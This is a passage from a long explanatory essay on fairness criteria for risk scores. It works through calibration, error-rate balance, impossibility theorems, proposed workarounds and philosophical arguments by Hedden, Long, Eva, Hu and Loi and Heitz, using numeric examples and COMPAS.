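The PPV is 80% in both A and C because everyone above the cut-off has a score of 0.8. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059 for C. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates will still differ by the ratio of their p/(1 − p) values, unless the cut-off produces no false positives or no true positives. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rate would be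 about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The same work translates error rates into penalties. Suppose a court gives two years to everyone it flags and one year to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average sentences in A and C then differ by one year times the difference between the groups' false positive rates, which comes to 0.14 years, or about seven weeks.

Predictive parity, which means equal PPVs across groups, is different from calibration. Suppose people above the cut-off have a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. If most flagged people in one group have 0.6 and most in another have 0.9, the PPVs will differ widely even though the scores are calibrated in both groups. The formula therefore rules out combining equal error rates with predictive parity, but it does not rule out combining equal error rates at one cut-off with calibration.

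### Equalizing one kind of error

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of error-rate balance can survive if calibration within groups must hold. They use "generalized" error rates, which are averages of scores: the generalized false positive rate is x in the proof above, and the generalized false negative rate is 1 − y. For a calibrated score,

1 − y = (1 − p)/p × x.

For a calibrated score, the generalized false negative rate plotted against the generalized false positive rate lies on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends only on the base rate. The slope is 1 for A and about 2.1 for C, so the lines meet only at the origin, where both errors are zero. Unless the scores are perfect, calibrated scores for A and C can match on either error rate or on one weighted sum of the two, but not on both rates or on two different weighted sums.

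To equalize one measure, the method makes predictions worse for the group that has the lower error. It picks a random share α of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because a random sample of the group has the outcome as often as the whole group does. The share required is

α = (target error − current error) / (error if everyone gets the base rate − current error).

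If the measure is the sum of the two generalized error rates, it is 0.64 for A and 0.735 for C. It would be 1 for A if everyone there had a score of 0.5, so α = (0.735 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 26%. Roughly 265 of the 1,000 people in A would get a score of 0.5, including some with strong evidence of high risk and some with strong evidence of low risk.

Equalizing a single error rate does much more harm in this example. Raising C's generalized false positive rate from 0.235 to A's 0.32 requires α = 1, which gives everyone in C a score of 0.32. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model then misses every person in C who has the outcome. The gap in generalized false negative rates doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. Equalizing false negative rates instead would give everyone in A the same score.

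Nobody in the group with more errors gains from this procedure. Pleiss and colleagues object to it, partly because people would find it hard to accept consequential decisions based on scores that were randomly made uninformative. But they prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates unless the original scores can be improved. A different method might spread the loss more evenly among the people affected, but it would not reduce the total.

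The results of their experiments depended heavily on the data. On an income dataset, they equalized generalized false negative rates between women and men, which widened the gap in false positive rates. For heart disease, they compared middle-aged adults with seniors and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The groups were already similar by that measure, so little had to change. For COMPAS, they could not equalize generalized false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend had an average score above the white base rate, so even giving every white defendant the base rate would not have closed the gap.

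### An accounting identity for imperfect scores

The impossibility theorem concerns scores that meet all the conditions exactly. Real scores violate each condition to some degree, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* shows how the violations are related. The result requires only that the score be calibrated for the population as a whole.

Let G be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in C. The net miscalibration by group, M, is a weighted sum, over all scores s, of the outcome rate in A minus the outcome rate in C at that score. The weight is the share of the population with that score times g(1 − g), where g is A's share of the people with that score. The factor g(1 − g) is large where both groups are well represented and zero where only one is present.

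The net error imbalance, I, is built in the same way. Among people with the same outcome, take the average score in A minus the average score in C, multiply by that outcome's share of the population and by g(1 − g) for the people with that outcome, and add up the two results. The identity is

M + I = MSE × D.

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − S)². D is A's share of the people with the outcome minus A's share of the people without it.

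The derivation uses the fact that G is either 0 or 1, so its covariance with any variable equals g(1 − g) times the difference between that variable's two group averages. M is therefore the average covariance of Y and G among people with the same score, and I is the average covariance of S and G among people with the same outcome.

1. The total covariance of Y and G is the average covariance within scores plus the covariance between the score-by-score averages. Overall calibration makes the average of Y at each score equal to S, so Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(S, G).

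2. Splitting Cov(S, G) by outcome in the same way gives Cov(S, G) = I + Cov(E[S | Y], E[G | Y]).

3. Y has only two values, so the average of G rises by D as Y goes from 0 to 1. It follows that Cov(Y, G) = D × Var(Y), and that the last term in step 2 is D × Cov(S, Y). Under overall calibration, Cov(S, Y) = Var(S).

4. Together these give M + I = D × (Var(Y) − Var(S)). For a calibrated score, the variance of the outcome that the score leaves unexplained is exactly its mean squared error.

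For A and C, M is zero because the score is calibrated within both groups. The imbalance is as follows.

| | Gap in average score, A minus C | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 0.180 | 0.0976 | 0.0176 |
| People without it | 0.085 | 0.1441 | 0.0122 |
| Sum | | | 0.0298 |

On the other side, the mean squared error is 0.16. A has 500 of the 820 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 without it (42.4%), so D is 0.186. The product is again 0.0298.

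If M and I are both zero, the right side must also be zero, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. The identity also covers cases where M and I are not both zero. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift the total between M and I, while one that lowers accuracy increases the total. The paper's own tests of fairness methods support this pattern. More accurate scores reduce the total.

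M and I are net figures, however, so opposite errors can cancel, which is a serious limitation when the concern is overconfidence. If we pool A with the overconfident group B and recalibrate the scores on the pooled data, the people who had 0.8 get 0.7, because 700 of the 1,000 have the outcome, and those who had 0.2 get 0.3. Base rates are equal, so D and the total are both zero. Yet at a score of 0.7, 80% of A and 60% of B have the outcome, and at 0.3 the shares are 20% and 40%. These differences of plus 20 and minus 20 points cancel, so M is zero. The gaps in average score, 0.08 among people with the outcome and −0.08 among people without it, also cancel.

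The model is now underconfident for A and overconfident for B, but neither net term shows this. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that offsetting errors may not be morally acceptable and suggests that a regulator could look at absolute gaps or the largest gap. Those measures would reveal the problem, but the identity doesn't hold for them.

More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when two groups' data differ, groups that pass any finite list of comparisons between their averages will still fail some other one. Their standard is very strict, though, because even a difference in a feature with no bearing on the outcome would count as a failure.

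### Separate rules for scores and decisions

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies both calibration and error-rate balance to the scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated within groups but apply error-rate balance only to the decisions made from those scores with one known cut-off. They prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores if, in each group, the outcome rate is at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among the others. Meeting both requirements then means finding decisions that satisfy this condition and have equal error rates across groups.

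Such decisions exist for A and C at a cut-off of 0.5. A court could flag a random 338 of the 500 people who score 0.8 in A, and nobody else in that group. In C, it could flag all 200 people who score 0.8 and a random 65 of the 800 who score 0.2. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 45.9%. Among flagged people, 80% in A and 65% in C have the outcome. Among the rest, 35% in A and 20% in C do. If each person's new score is the percentage for flagged or unflagged people in their group, the scores are calibrated within both groups, and a court that detains everyone above 0.5 will make exactly these decisions.

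This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average scores still differ. Among people with the outcome, the average is 0.59 in A and 0.44 in C. The PPVs also differ, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

Equalizing the error rates raises the number of wrong decisions among the 2,000 people from 400 to about 536, and no other rule with equal error rates would make fewer. In A, the number of missed cases more than doubles. In C, a random draw causes the court to detain 65 people with a risk of 20%. The equality also depends on the cut-off, so a court that preferred 0.7 would detain 338 people in A and none in C. Reich and Vijaykumar can protect against small changes in the cut-off by keeping scores out of a range around it, but this leaves fewer solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

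The trade-off can be milder on real data. Reich and Vijaykumar produced calibrated scores from COMPAS with equal error rates for Black and white defendants at a cut-off of 0.54. They also simulated a lender that used survey data to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate score would have approved 79.5% of reliable payers with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Equalizing these approval rates brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by only 3%, though this equalized just one of the two error rates, which is easier than equalizing both. Leaving out sensitive features was worse for both groups, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8%.

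Another option, studied in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), is to let the classifier decline to decide some cases. In the example, the model could make decisions for everyone in A but, in C, only for the 200 people at 0.8 and a random 200 of those at 0.2. Among the people with a decision, both error rates would be 20% in each group, and the PPVs would also match. But 600 people in C and none in A would have to wait for some other procedure, and these rates don't include its errors.

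### Changing the base rates or the conditions

Equal base rates also remove the conflict, and in some settings base rates can change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people whose decision to comply with a rule depends partly on how an algorithm will classify them. An institution first equalizes error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then sets different rewards or penalties for each group so that the groups comply equally often. This makes error rates and PPVs equal, but people in different groups may pay different fines for the same classification. The method also needs an outcome that people can choose, so it could apply to tax compliance but hardly to an inherited disease.

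In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) keep the usual conditions but allow small violations. They find that many models can then satisfy several conditions at once. How much this helps depends on the base rates. Between A and C, the gaps in average score were 0.18 and 0.085, which are not small. If C had a base rate of 45% and the same two calibrated scores, the gaps would shrink to about 0.036 and 0.029, which many practitioners would probably accept.

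Other proposals change one of the conditions. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) defines a fair model as one whose predicted rate for each group matches the group's actual rate. Calibration within groups guarantees this, by step 1 of the proof. This definition avoids the conflict only because it drops error-rate balance.

Philosophers have proposed weakening calibration instead. Their criterion, Spanning, requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. It rules out a model that gives every member of a group a score above the group's base rate, and it is compatible with equal error rates. For instance, the model could give 0.8 to everyone flagged by the randomized rule above and 0.2 to everyone else. Among people with the same outcome, the scores would then have the same distribution in A and C,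 and both base rates would lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

Spanning offers almost no protection against overconfidence. Group B meets it even though each of its scores is 20 points too extreme, and making them more extreme would only widen the range that must contain the base rate. Its proponents present spanning as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Combining it with error-rate balance does exclude more models, but it still doesn't require a score of 0.8 to mean anything close to 80%.

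The conflict can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income or the cost of care. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether the outcome is above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. Even so, the predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 are each right on average for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

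The model makes errors only within each half, where group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Such cases may be rare in practice, since the example requires a feature that identifies each person's half without error. The same work proves that the conflict returns if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and average predictions differ no more than the outcomes themselves do. The example violates the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at one half. Many cautious prediction methods are likely to meet that condition because they pull estimates towards the average.

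### What a miscalibrated model can gain

The theorems rule out balance for calibrated scores when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Uncalibrated scores can lack balance too. The original scores for groups A and B have neither calibration nor equal error rates.

Miscalibration can produce balance only if the score overpredicts for the group with the lower base rate, relative to the other group. In the proof, the average score of a group with base rate p is x + p(y − x). If x and y are the same in two groups and prediction is imperfect, the average score rises more slowly than the base rate. For example, the version of A and C with the randomized scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has complete balance, but A's average score is 40%, below its base rate of 50%, and C's is 36%, above its base rate of 32%.

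When base rates differ, overconfidence that leaves a group's average score correct cannot equalize the groups' average scores both among people with the outcome and among people without it, however large the overconfidence is. It can make the gaps look smaller, though. With the original scores, the gap between A and B is 0.12 among people with the outcome and among people without it. Correcting B's scores widens both gaps to 0.16, although it changes no decision at a cut-off of 0.5. An auditor who tracked only average scores would conclude that the correction had made the model less fair. Closing the remaining gaps without making predictions worse for A would require better information about people in B.

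## Whether a score must mean the same thing for every group

If fairness required both calibration within groups and error-rate balance, almost every useful score would be unfair, because base rates usually differ and predictions are rarely perfect. Some researchers accept that conclusion and describe unavoidable trade-offs between kinds of fairness. Several philosophers have instead asked whether both conditions matter to fairness. The best-known view is that calibration matters but error-rate balance does not, because a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it.

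### The argument from evidence

A judge uses a risk score as evidence about the person in court. If a score of 0.8 goes with an 80% risk in group A but only 60% in group B, a judge who takes the score at face value will treat people with different risks as equally dangerous. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this looks like treating people differently because of their group. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also connects a score meaning the same thing for each group with what one ought to believe.

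Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. An interviewer who rejects someone for poor eye contact may be unfair to that person, but this is a different kind of unfairness if the eye contact has nothing to do with the person's group.

The argument compares groups, so it supports only same-score parity. Hedden grants this in a footnote and suggests that also requiring 80% of the people at 0.8 to have the outcome is a matter of accuracy. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, are less sure. Suppose only 20% of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in every group. The score means the same thing for everyone, but it greatly exaggerates everyone's risk, which is arguably unfair too. The scores of A and B fail both conditions, so the argument applies to them either way.

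Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains what happens when someone acts on a score that means different things for different groups. Suppose that a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and that judges, unaware of this, detained everyone with a score of 8 or higher. Among defendants who scored 8, detention would be a mistake for 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants. The effect would be the same as if the judges had used correct scores but detained white defendants at 8 or higher and Black defendants at 6 or higher.

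Long considers this unfair because a threshold reflects a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let TP, FP, TN and FN be the values of a correct detention, a needless detention, a correct release and a mistaken release. Detaining someone is better in expectation than releasing them if their risk is above

p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

If correct decisions count as 0, a needless detention as −4 and a mistaken release as −1, then p* is 4/5. A court that detains at 80% therefore treats a needless detention as four times as bad as a mistaken release. If the same court unknowingly detains members of another group at 60%, it treats a needless detention in that group as only 1.5 times as bad.

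Long accepts that detention may do more harm in some groups than in others, which could justify different thresholds, but a miscalibrated score would match those differences only by luck. He also doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, since a calibrated score can be needlessly inaccurate. For group B, the hidden threshold is stricter only at high cut-offs. B's scores of 0.2 correspond to a 40% risk, so a court that meant to detain everyone with a risk above 30% would be more lenient towards B than it intended.

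### Coins in two rooms

Hedden argues against the other criteria with an imaginary example in which the predictor seems faultless. Each person in a population gets a random coin and a random assignment to room A or room B. Each coin has a label with its true probability of landing heads. The predictor takes the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden tests eleven proposed criteria of fairness. Calibration within groups holds because the labels are true. The other ten criteria require the two rooms to match on the following measures, but the rooms differ on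 all of them.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
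| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

It is hard to see how this predictor could be unfair to people in either room. It ignores the room and uses the one relevant fact about each person, which is not a proxy for the room. No other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, since a perfectly fair predictor can violate all of them at once, even when base rates are equal.

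The rooms differ because the coins in room A have labels further from 0.5 than those in room B, so their flips are easier to predict. Room B is a small version of group B with its scores corrected to 0.6 and 0.4, and it has the same error rates of 40%. If Hedden is right, the errors that remain in group B after the correction need not be unfair, although the original overconfidence may have been.

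Hedden answers the objection that fairness is not at stake when nobody acts on the predictions. He replies that we could add prizes that depend on the scores and on how the coins land, and still nobody would be worse off because of their room. The argument also applies to any calibrated score for reoffending or loan default if we sort the people into two rooms at random. The score may violate the ten criteria, depending on who ends up in which room, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if past injustice affected the information behind the scores.

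This example satisfies calibration, but that doesn't prove that fairness requires it. A counterexample can only show that a criterion is unnecessary, and the labels here guarantee calibration. The example also satisfies every condition that follows from calibration, even one as weak as Spanning. Hedden therefore claims only that calibration may be necessary, and his positive reason for thinking so is the argument from evidence.

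A variant of the example shows that calibration can require using group membership, which many people think fairness forbids. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A predictor can then be calibrated within both rooms only by using the room each coin is in. Hedden would rather allow this than give up calibration. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) calls it an overlooked fact that calibration requires different treatment for groups with different base rates, but Hedden made much the same point in a footnote five years earlier.

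Correcting group B's scores may also require using group membership, even though both groups have the same base rate. The argument from evidence is an objection to a hidden difference in treatment, and the correction may replace it with an open one.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The coins show that a fair predictor can have unequal false positive rates. Long goes further and argues that unequal rates are never unfair in themselves. He imagines a course with two classes of 30 students. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives go to papers that deserved an A.

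| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 out of 20 (10%) | 4 out of 10 (40%) |

Filbert, a student in the second class, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in the first class. Long thinks this complaint fails, because a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either class, so Filbert has no reason to prefer the first. If the teacher had marked the first class more harshly and given 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong, the false positive rate there would be 15%, still far below the second class's 40%. But a B in the first class would then have a 25% chance of being wrong, so Filbert would have a reason to prefer the second class. Long's general principle is that a difference between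 groups is not unfair to a group's members if it gives them no reason to prefer the other group.

However, the 20% is the chance that a B is wrong. Among students who deserve an A, those in the second class are four times as likely to get a B. Long's conclusion is still right if the teacher ignores which class a paper comes from, since Filbert's paper would then have got the same grade in the first class. The higher rate would mean only that the A papers in the second class look more like B papers. If the teacher expects weaker work from the second class and marks down its borderline papers, Filbert has a reason to want to move, and 20% of the Bs could still be wrong in each class.

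Long also objects to what equal false positive rates would require in other settings. Suppose a government gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had the higher base rate, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them. Some would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money. Long suspects that equal rates seem attractive because people are thinking of lotteries. If 150 people are all fit for a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery excludes men and women at the same rate. A court can't do the same for people who will not reoffend, because it doesn't know who they are.

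### Whether people are like coins

In Hedden's example, each coin's label describes only that coin, and someone could learn the coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so a model has to predict what one person will do from what other people did. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that Hedden's example therefore has little bearing on most applications of machine learning. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) accepts that Hedden's argument is correct within its limits, but holds that the criteria it rejects may still be necessary for models that learn from many people.

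The objection is stronger against the coin example than against Hedden's more general version, which starts from any calibrated score, including one that a model learned from thousands of other people. In that version, sorting people into rooms at random still produces unequal error rates without unfairness, so fairness does not require equal error rates from every model of this kind.

But unlike the randomly assigned rooms in Hedden's example, race and sex affect people's circumstances and the records that a model learns from, and a model's predictions about one group may be based mainly on data from another. Hedden stresses that his rooms have no history of oppression and no influence on how the coins land. His example therefore leaves open whether unequal error rates between real groups are a sign of unfairness, and he accepts that they may be some evidence of it. The objection doesn't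 affect the argument from evidence, which applies equally to models that learn from many people.

### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva rejects the claim that calibration is necessary for fairness and proposes base rate tracking as a requirement. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states it as an equation between two differences. For groups a and b,

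E(S | G = a) − E(S | G = b) = P(Y = 1 | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = b).

The left side is the difference between the groups' average scores and the right side is the difference between their base rates. The idea is that a model must treat groups differently to the extent that they differ, but no further. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, it would be unfair to give both the same average score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether groups that differ must be treated differently. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers differ in risk, and many people see that as fair.

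Eva argues against calibration with an example, which Hu reproduces, of a model that predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5% and those with bad credit get 10%. Among young drivers, the true accident rate is 3.75% whether their credit is good or bad. Among old drivers, it is 2.5% for those with good credit and 5% for those with bad credit. Old drivers are therefore safer than young ones at a score of 5% and more dangerous at 10%. If the four combinations of age and credit are the same size, the two age groups have the same average score and the same base rate. Eva concludes that the model is fair to both.

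Hu doubts that many people would agree. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and the opposite error, which benefits old drivers with bad credit, is little comfort. Credit also has no relation to accidents among the young drivers, yet the model doubles the score of those with bad credit.

Group B meets Eva's criterion because the model's errors for that group offset each other in the same way. It would still pass if the model gave half the group a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The criterion does rule out a model that exaggerates one group's average risk more than another's.

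The equation can hold even when both groups' scores are too high by the same amount. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one group has a score of 5/6 and everyone in another has 1/2, while the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. Both groups' scores are 1/6 too high, so the equation holds. Eva also considers a version that uses ratios instead of differences. This example fails that version because 5/6 is 1.25 times 2/3, while 1/2 is 1.5 times 1/3. B passes it too.

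One reason to prefer a weaker condition than calibration would be that it might be compatible with error-rate balance. Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking is not, outside the usual exceptions. With x and y again standing for the average scores of people without and with the outcome, and p for the base rate, a group's average score exceeds its base rate by

x − p(x + 1 − y).

Balance requires x, the average score of people without the outcome, and y, the average score of people with it, to be the same in every group. Base rate tracking requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate p to be the same in every group. That difference equals x − p(x + 1 − y). If base rates differ, both criteria can hold only if x + 1 − y is zero, which means perfect prediction. The ratio version of base rate tracking leads to the same result.

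Eva presents base rate tracking as necessary for fairness and expects people to combine it with other criteria, so B's passing it doesn't refute him. But it does show that his criterion can't replace calibration when the concern is overconfidence. Applying the criterion to a tool such as COMPAS also takes some interpretation, because its scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, by Crespo, Rando and colleagues, offers four ways to measure COMPAS's performance.

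### The reference class problem

Hu accepts that it would be good if scores meant the same thing for everyone, but denies that calibration within groups can ensure it. In her example, a model gives a score of 8, meant to signal an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people in eight categories. The table gives the share of each category that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
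| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated for every combination of race and age, but not by sex. COMPAS had a similar pattern in Broward County, where reoffending rates among people with the same score differed more by sex than by race.

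Emily is a white, 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. The risk at that score is 80% among white people and also 80% among 20-year-olds. It is 67.5% among women, 65% among white women, and 70% among white women aged 20. A person belongs to many groups with different rates of the outcome, and we cannot tell from the rates alone which group is the right one for judging that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later gave it its name.

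The natural choice is the narrowest group, which gives 70% for Emily, but a group's rate becomes less reliable as the group shrinks. Each further fact about her, which might be a disability, a job or a criminal record, narrows the group until she is the only member. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group with reliable statistics. Alan Hájek, whose work Hu draws on, doubts that any such rule will succeed.

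Anyone who says that a score means the same for Emily as for a Black man because it is calibrated by race assumes that race is the right reference class for both. According to Hu, defenders of calibration don't argue for this assumption, and it is probably false. If it were true, no other fact about Emily, including her sex, should change anyone's estimate of her risk. A general method for finding the right reference class wouldn't save the argument, because anyone who had one could look up each person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

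Calibration for every group would avoid the problem, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor achieves it. The scores for group A are calibrated, yet 100 of the 500 people with a score of 0.8 do not have the outcome. If we treat those 100 as a group, their rate is 0%, and the rate among the other 400 is 100%. We can find miscalibrated groups like these for any predictor that is ever uncertain or wrong.

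This proof relies on groups that nobody could pick out before the outcomes are known. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) considers groups defined by the information a model receives. A predictor that gives the true frequency of the outcome for each combination of features is calibrated in all these groups, although it will still be wrong about many individuals. Hedden's label-reader, for example, is calibrated for any group that could be chosen before the coins land. But no real model has all the true frequencies, and people also differ in ways that its data don't record. Hu's claim is too strong as a theorem about groups that can be identified in advance, but it fairly describes the models that courts and hospitals use.

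### Two replies to Hu

Defenders of calibration could reply that scores mean the same for women as a group as for men as a group, and that they never meant anyone to draw conclusions about Emily. Hu answers that a model scores individuals, and a woman has no separate "woman score" besides her own. A claim about the average woman also gives a judge no guidance about the woman in court, and calibration was attractive because it seemed to give that guidance. Hu also worries that the average member of a group tends to reflect its better-off members and hide the worst-off.

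The other reply is Hedden's own position, that miscalibration is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. Hu objects that a judge who looks only at Emily's score is not treating her as a woman any more than as a white person or a 20-year-old. The model combined many features to produce the score, so a statistic about women cannot show whether her sex is the reason the score is wrong. Sometimes it is, since a group may be small in the training data and may follow a different pattern from the majority, so that the model fits its members badly. Hu's point is that establishing this requires facts about the model and its data beyond a gap in calibration.

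### What remains of the argument

Hu's objection is stronger against a score that passes a calibration check than against one that fails. Emily's case shows that passing the check by race reveals little about whether two people's scores mean the same thing, whereas a score that fails gives the same number to at least some people with different risks. Hu concedes this in a footnote but attributes it to a failure of calibration in the population as a whole. But pooled scores can be perfectly calibrated even when the scores for each group are not, because opposite errors in two groups can cancel.

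A failed check is also a reason to change the scores. In Hu's example, suppose a developer replaces the 80% score with 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. The average distance between a person's score and the rate in their own category falls from 12.5 percentage points to 7.5. Emily's score falls from 80% to 67.5%, much closer to the 70% rate for her category. But the new scores are worse for Black people aged 35, for whom 80% was exactly right. Their scores are now 12.5 points too high for men and too low for women by the same amount.

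The correction also disturbs calibration by race. Among men with a new score of 92.5%, 90% of Black men and 95% of white men have the outcome. These gaps are small, but a developer who corrects one grouping at a time may keep creating errors in others. Multicalibration aims to calibrate a model for many overlapping groups at once, but Hu responds that any imperfect model will still be miscalibrated for some group.

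Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more optimistic in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They separate the problem of finding one person's probability from that of making predictions about many people at once, and argue that statistical methods can't solve the first but can greatly reduce the second. A court or hospital that scores thousands of people has the second problem, and its scores can become more consistent with the evidence from many groups even if nobody ever determines any one person's true risk. This supports using calibration to find and reduce errors, but it doesn't guarantee that two people with the same score have the same risk.

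*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* treats the failure as a matter of degree, which also makes sense. A difference of one percentage point between groups at the same score gives a judge almost no reason to distrust the score, but the 20-point difference between A and B could change a decision.

A calibration gap between groups does not by itself show that miscalibration wrongs people *because of* their group. Part of the racial gap in the health-care score, for example, came from an error about a subgroup made up largely of people with hypertension. White patients in that subgroup had the same complaint about the error as Black patients in it, and Black patients outside it had no such complaint. But if a model is overconfident about members of B because its developers collected too little data on them, everyone in B whose score is wrong for that reason can attribute the error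 to their group membership.

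## Whether miscalibration harms the group it affects

Members of group B might object to their scores simply because the scores make them worse off. If miscalibration is unfair because of the harm it does, then its unfairness depends on how people use the scores as well as on how wrong the scores are. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, work through two imaginary cases and conclude that miscalibration is unfair in only one.

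### A definition of discrimination

Loi and Heitz equate unfairness with a kind of discrimination that is generally wrong. Their definition comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Someone discriminates against Bob, compared with Ann, if five conditions hold:

1. Bob has some property that Ann lacks, or the discriminator believes so.
2. The discriminator treats Bob worse than Ann.
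3. Bob's having the property is the reason for the worse treatment.
4. The property is membership in a socially salient group, such as a sex or an ethnic group. Having an even house number would not count.
5. Many acts of this type make people with the property worse off relative to others, or would do so. Alternatively, the discriminator acts from hostility towards them or from a belief that they are inferior.

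The fifth condition keeps the definition from being too broad. Without it, a heterosexual man who turns down other men would count as discriminating against them. Nobody in the two cases acts out of hostility, so whether they count as discrimination depends on whether the scores leave one group worse off.

### Ann and Bob choose films

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a recommendation system that scores films by how likely each person is to enjoy them. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and doing something else is worth 0. If their chance of liking a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5.

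Ann's scores are calibrated, and Bob's are not. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Ann's average benefit per film offered is

∫ (2p − 1) dp from 0.5 to 1 = 0.25,

and no other rule would give her more. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, up to a maximum of 1. He then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average benefit falls to 0.21. The loss comes from the films with a chance between 0.3 and 0.5, which he would do better to skip.

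Overconfidence has a different effect. Suppose Bob's scores are 1.5 times as far from 0.5 as they should be, so that a true chance of 0.7 becomes 0.8. He still watches exactly the films he has a better than even chance of liking, so he loses nothing. Loi and Heitz acknowledge such exceptions but consider them rare, because people differ in what else they could be doing. If Bob has a good book worth 0.5, he should watch a film only if his chance of liking it is above 0.75. He would then average 0.5625 with calibrated scores but only about 0.556 with the overconfident ones, which lead him to watch any film with a true chance above two thirds.

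That is a loss of about 1%. If chances are spread evenly, the loss is the square of the difference between the chance at which Bob starts watching and the chance at which he should. Small errors therefore cause very little loss, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Loi and Heitz conclude that the system discriminates against Bob as a man, provided it treats all men and women this way. They stipulate that his sex is the reason for his worse scores, which Hu thinks is hard to establish for a real model. They also assume that Bob takes the scores at face value. Someone who watches dozens of films scored 0.6 and enjoys only 40% of them will eventually notice that the scores are too high, but a patient or defendant who gets a single score has no such opportunity.

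Bob's loss comes from the errors in his own scores, not from the difference between his scores and Ann's. If her scores also became 0.2 too high, same-score parity would hold again, neither would be worse off than the other, and the discrimination would be gone. But Ann would lose 0.04 per film, and Bob would gain nothing.

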